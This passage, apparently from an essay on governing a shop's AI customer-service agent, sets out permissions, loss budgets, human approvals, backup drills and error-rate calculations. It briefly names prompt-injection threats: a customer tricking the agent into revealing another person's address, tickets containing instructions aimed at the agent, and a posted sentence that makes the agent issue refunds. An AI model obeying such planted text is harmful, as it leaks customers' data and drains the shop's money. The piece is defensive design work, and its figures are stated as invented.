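| Change a delivery address | Until the courier collects at 5 p.m. | 1 hour 40 minutes before collection, 6 days after | After collection, a parcel at a stranger's door | Runs freely until 3 p.m., then waits until morning |
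| Refund up to £40 | None | 1 hour 20 minutes to correct the accounts | The money | Runs within a budget |
| Send a replacement coat worth £80 | Until the courier collects | 1 hour 20 minutes to correct the accounts | The coat, once it has left | Runs within a budget |
| Write an email in its own words | None | No reliable figure | Anything the customer learned or was promised | Waits for approval |
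| Export the customer list | None | Impossible | Strangers' knowledge of the list | Refused |

Looking up an order is safe only because the shop restricts the tool to orders from the customer who opened the ticket. If the agent could read everyone's orders, a customer could trick it into revealing somebody else's address.

For standard replies, the agent chooses from texts that staff have written. The worst it can do is send the wrong one, such as telling a customer that an order has shipped when it hasn't. The hourly report compares each reply with the order, and the clerk sends a correction when the two don't match. The shop has decided in advance to accept that a customer may be misinformed for about an hour and then get an apology.

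When the agent merges two records, the database keeps the originals for 30 days. The nightly backup preserves the links between customers and their orders, which staff need in order to separate the records correctly.

The time of day matters for address changes because the clerk has to correct any mistakes before the courier arrives. The agent may make at most ten changes in any hour, and each takes the clerk four minutes to correct. Allowing an hour to notice and 40 minutes to correct all ten, the clerk can fix a mistake made at 3 p.m. by 4.40 p.m., which is early enough. If a customer asks for a change at 4 p.m., the shop's system holds the parcel for the next day's collection and makes the change in the morning. This delays the parcel by a day but doesn't need anyone's approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes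 deferral among six responses that a control system should have besides allowing and refusing. The others are pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request and rolling back.

The shop can't count on customers to return money or coats, so it treats both as lost. The £500 limit must cover refunds and replacements together, because an agent that goes wrong could use up both budgets on the same day. The shop starts with £340 for refunds and two replacement coats, worth £160 in total. Its payment and warehouse systems enforce these caps, and anything above them goes to a person. If the agent hands work to a second agent, both must draw on the same £500. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build this into their delegation rules, which let a budget shrink but never grow as one agent calls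 another.

An email in the agent's own words could promise a discount or give false advice about a return, and the shop can't predict when the customer will act on it, so a person approves each one. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, explains how to keep such an approval from covering more than the person saw. The approval applies to one exact text and one recipient, works once, and expires after 15 minutes in the slides' example. Just before sending the email, the software checks that nothing has changed. If nobody is available to approve the email, it remains unsent.

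The agent never needs to export the customer list to answer a ticket, so the shop removes that permission from the agent's credentials. An approval prompt would be a weaker safeguard, because a tired reviewer could approve the export.

The shop then has to check the worst sequence of permitted actions. If the agent made every kind of mistake within the same hour, the clerk would need 15 minutes for the replies, 90 for the merged records, 40 for the addresses and 20 for the refunds and coats:

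60 + 15 + 90 + 40 + 20 = 225 minutes

That is three and three-quarter hours, 15 minutes under the limit, provided the clerk corrects the addresses before the courier arrives. A ninth unsupervised action with a 20-minute repair would exceed the limit, although it would pass easily on its own. The shop could make room for it by hiring a second clerk or speeding up the repair of merged records.

### When a backup drill fails

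The shop repeats its drills every week. One Monday, staff try to separate two merged records and find that the links between customers and orders are missing from the backup. A software update renamed the table that stores them two days after the previous drill, and the backup program has skipped it since. Staff use old emails and invoices to work out which orders belong to whom, which takes 29 hours. Including the hour it takes to notice the mistake, the recovery time for merged records rises from two and a half hours to 30.

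From that moment, merging records fails the four-hour limit, and every merge has to wait for a person. The agent still runs on the same model and makes as few mistakes as it did the week before, so a rule based on the likelihood of mistakes would not have changed its permissions. The other seven actions don't depend on the missing table, so their permissions stay the same.

The failed drill also means that the agent spent the past five days merging records without a working backup. Staff need to check those merges while the emails and invoices that could correct them are still easy to find. Weekly drills limit such a gap to about a week, and daily drills would limit it to a day.

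The permission should end automatically if a drill fails or doesn't happen, because people busy repairing a backup may forget to restrict an agent. Waghmare and Sufi apply the same principle to single actions. An edit can count as restorable only if the system first confirms that it has saved the old version. In tests where the system couldn't save the old version, their software treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it every time.

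Restoring the permission takes longer than removing it, because one successful drill after the repair isn't enough. The shop could require 20 clean drills, as it did at the start. Until then, a few duplicate records may wait for a clerk, which makes little difference to customers.

### Where likelihood comes back

So far the shop hasn't used the agent's error rate, but it needs that rate to decide how to spend the £500. Staff have checked 3,000 of the agent's proposed refunds and 300 of its proposed replacements, and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 0.1% for refunds and 1% for replacements. A wrong refund costs up to £40 and a wrong replacement £80, plus £10 of staff time in each case. Checking a request takes 30 seconds, or 25p. The highest expected loss from leaving one request unchecked is:

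- Refund: 0.1% × £50 = 5p
- Replacement: 1% × £90 = 90p

It is therefore cheaper to let refunds through and check replacements. Replacements are within the shop's limit on losses, but the agent's record with them is too short. They would qualify to go through unchecked after about 1,080 checks without an error, since 3/1,080 × £90 is 25p. At ten replacements a day, the agent needs another 78 days.

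The shop moves the whole £500 to refunds. It usually makes 30 refunds a day, averaging £25, and the agent writes about 40 emails a day in its own words. The change affects the number of approvals as follows:

| Requests that need approval each day | £340 for refunds, £160 for coats | £500 for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the agent's own words | 40 | 40 |
| Refunds | 17 | 10 |
| Replacement coats | 8 | 10 |
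| Total | 65 | 60 |

Checking every replacement reduces the total because the money for one coat covers about three refunds. Sixty approvals take half an hour, compared with more than four hours at the rate in the retail tasks. The saving comes from the budget, the standard replies and the tested repairs, which Waghmare and Sufi's comparison didn't include. It also depends on invented figures, so a real shop would have to count its own prompts.

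The reviewer can also read the 60 requests in order of how likely each email is to be wrong. An email that mentions a discount, or answers a ticket containing what look like instructions to the agent, is more likely to be wrong than a reply about sleeve lengths. The reviewer should read it early in the day, before getting tired. Emails judged less likely to be wrong can wait until later, but the reviewer must still read them before they are sent.

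The agent's record doesn't affect the £500 limit itself. After 30,000 clean refunds, the expected loss per refund would be half a penny, but the shop should raise the limit only if it can afford to lose more in a day. If a customer posts a sentence online that makes the agent refund anyone who uses it, the old error rate will no longer apply. The agent will then pay out the rest of that day's £500, and a person will have to review any further refunds.
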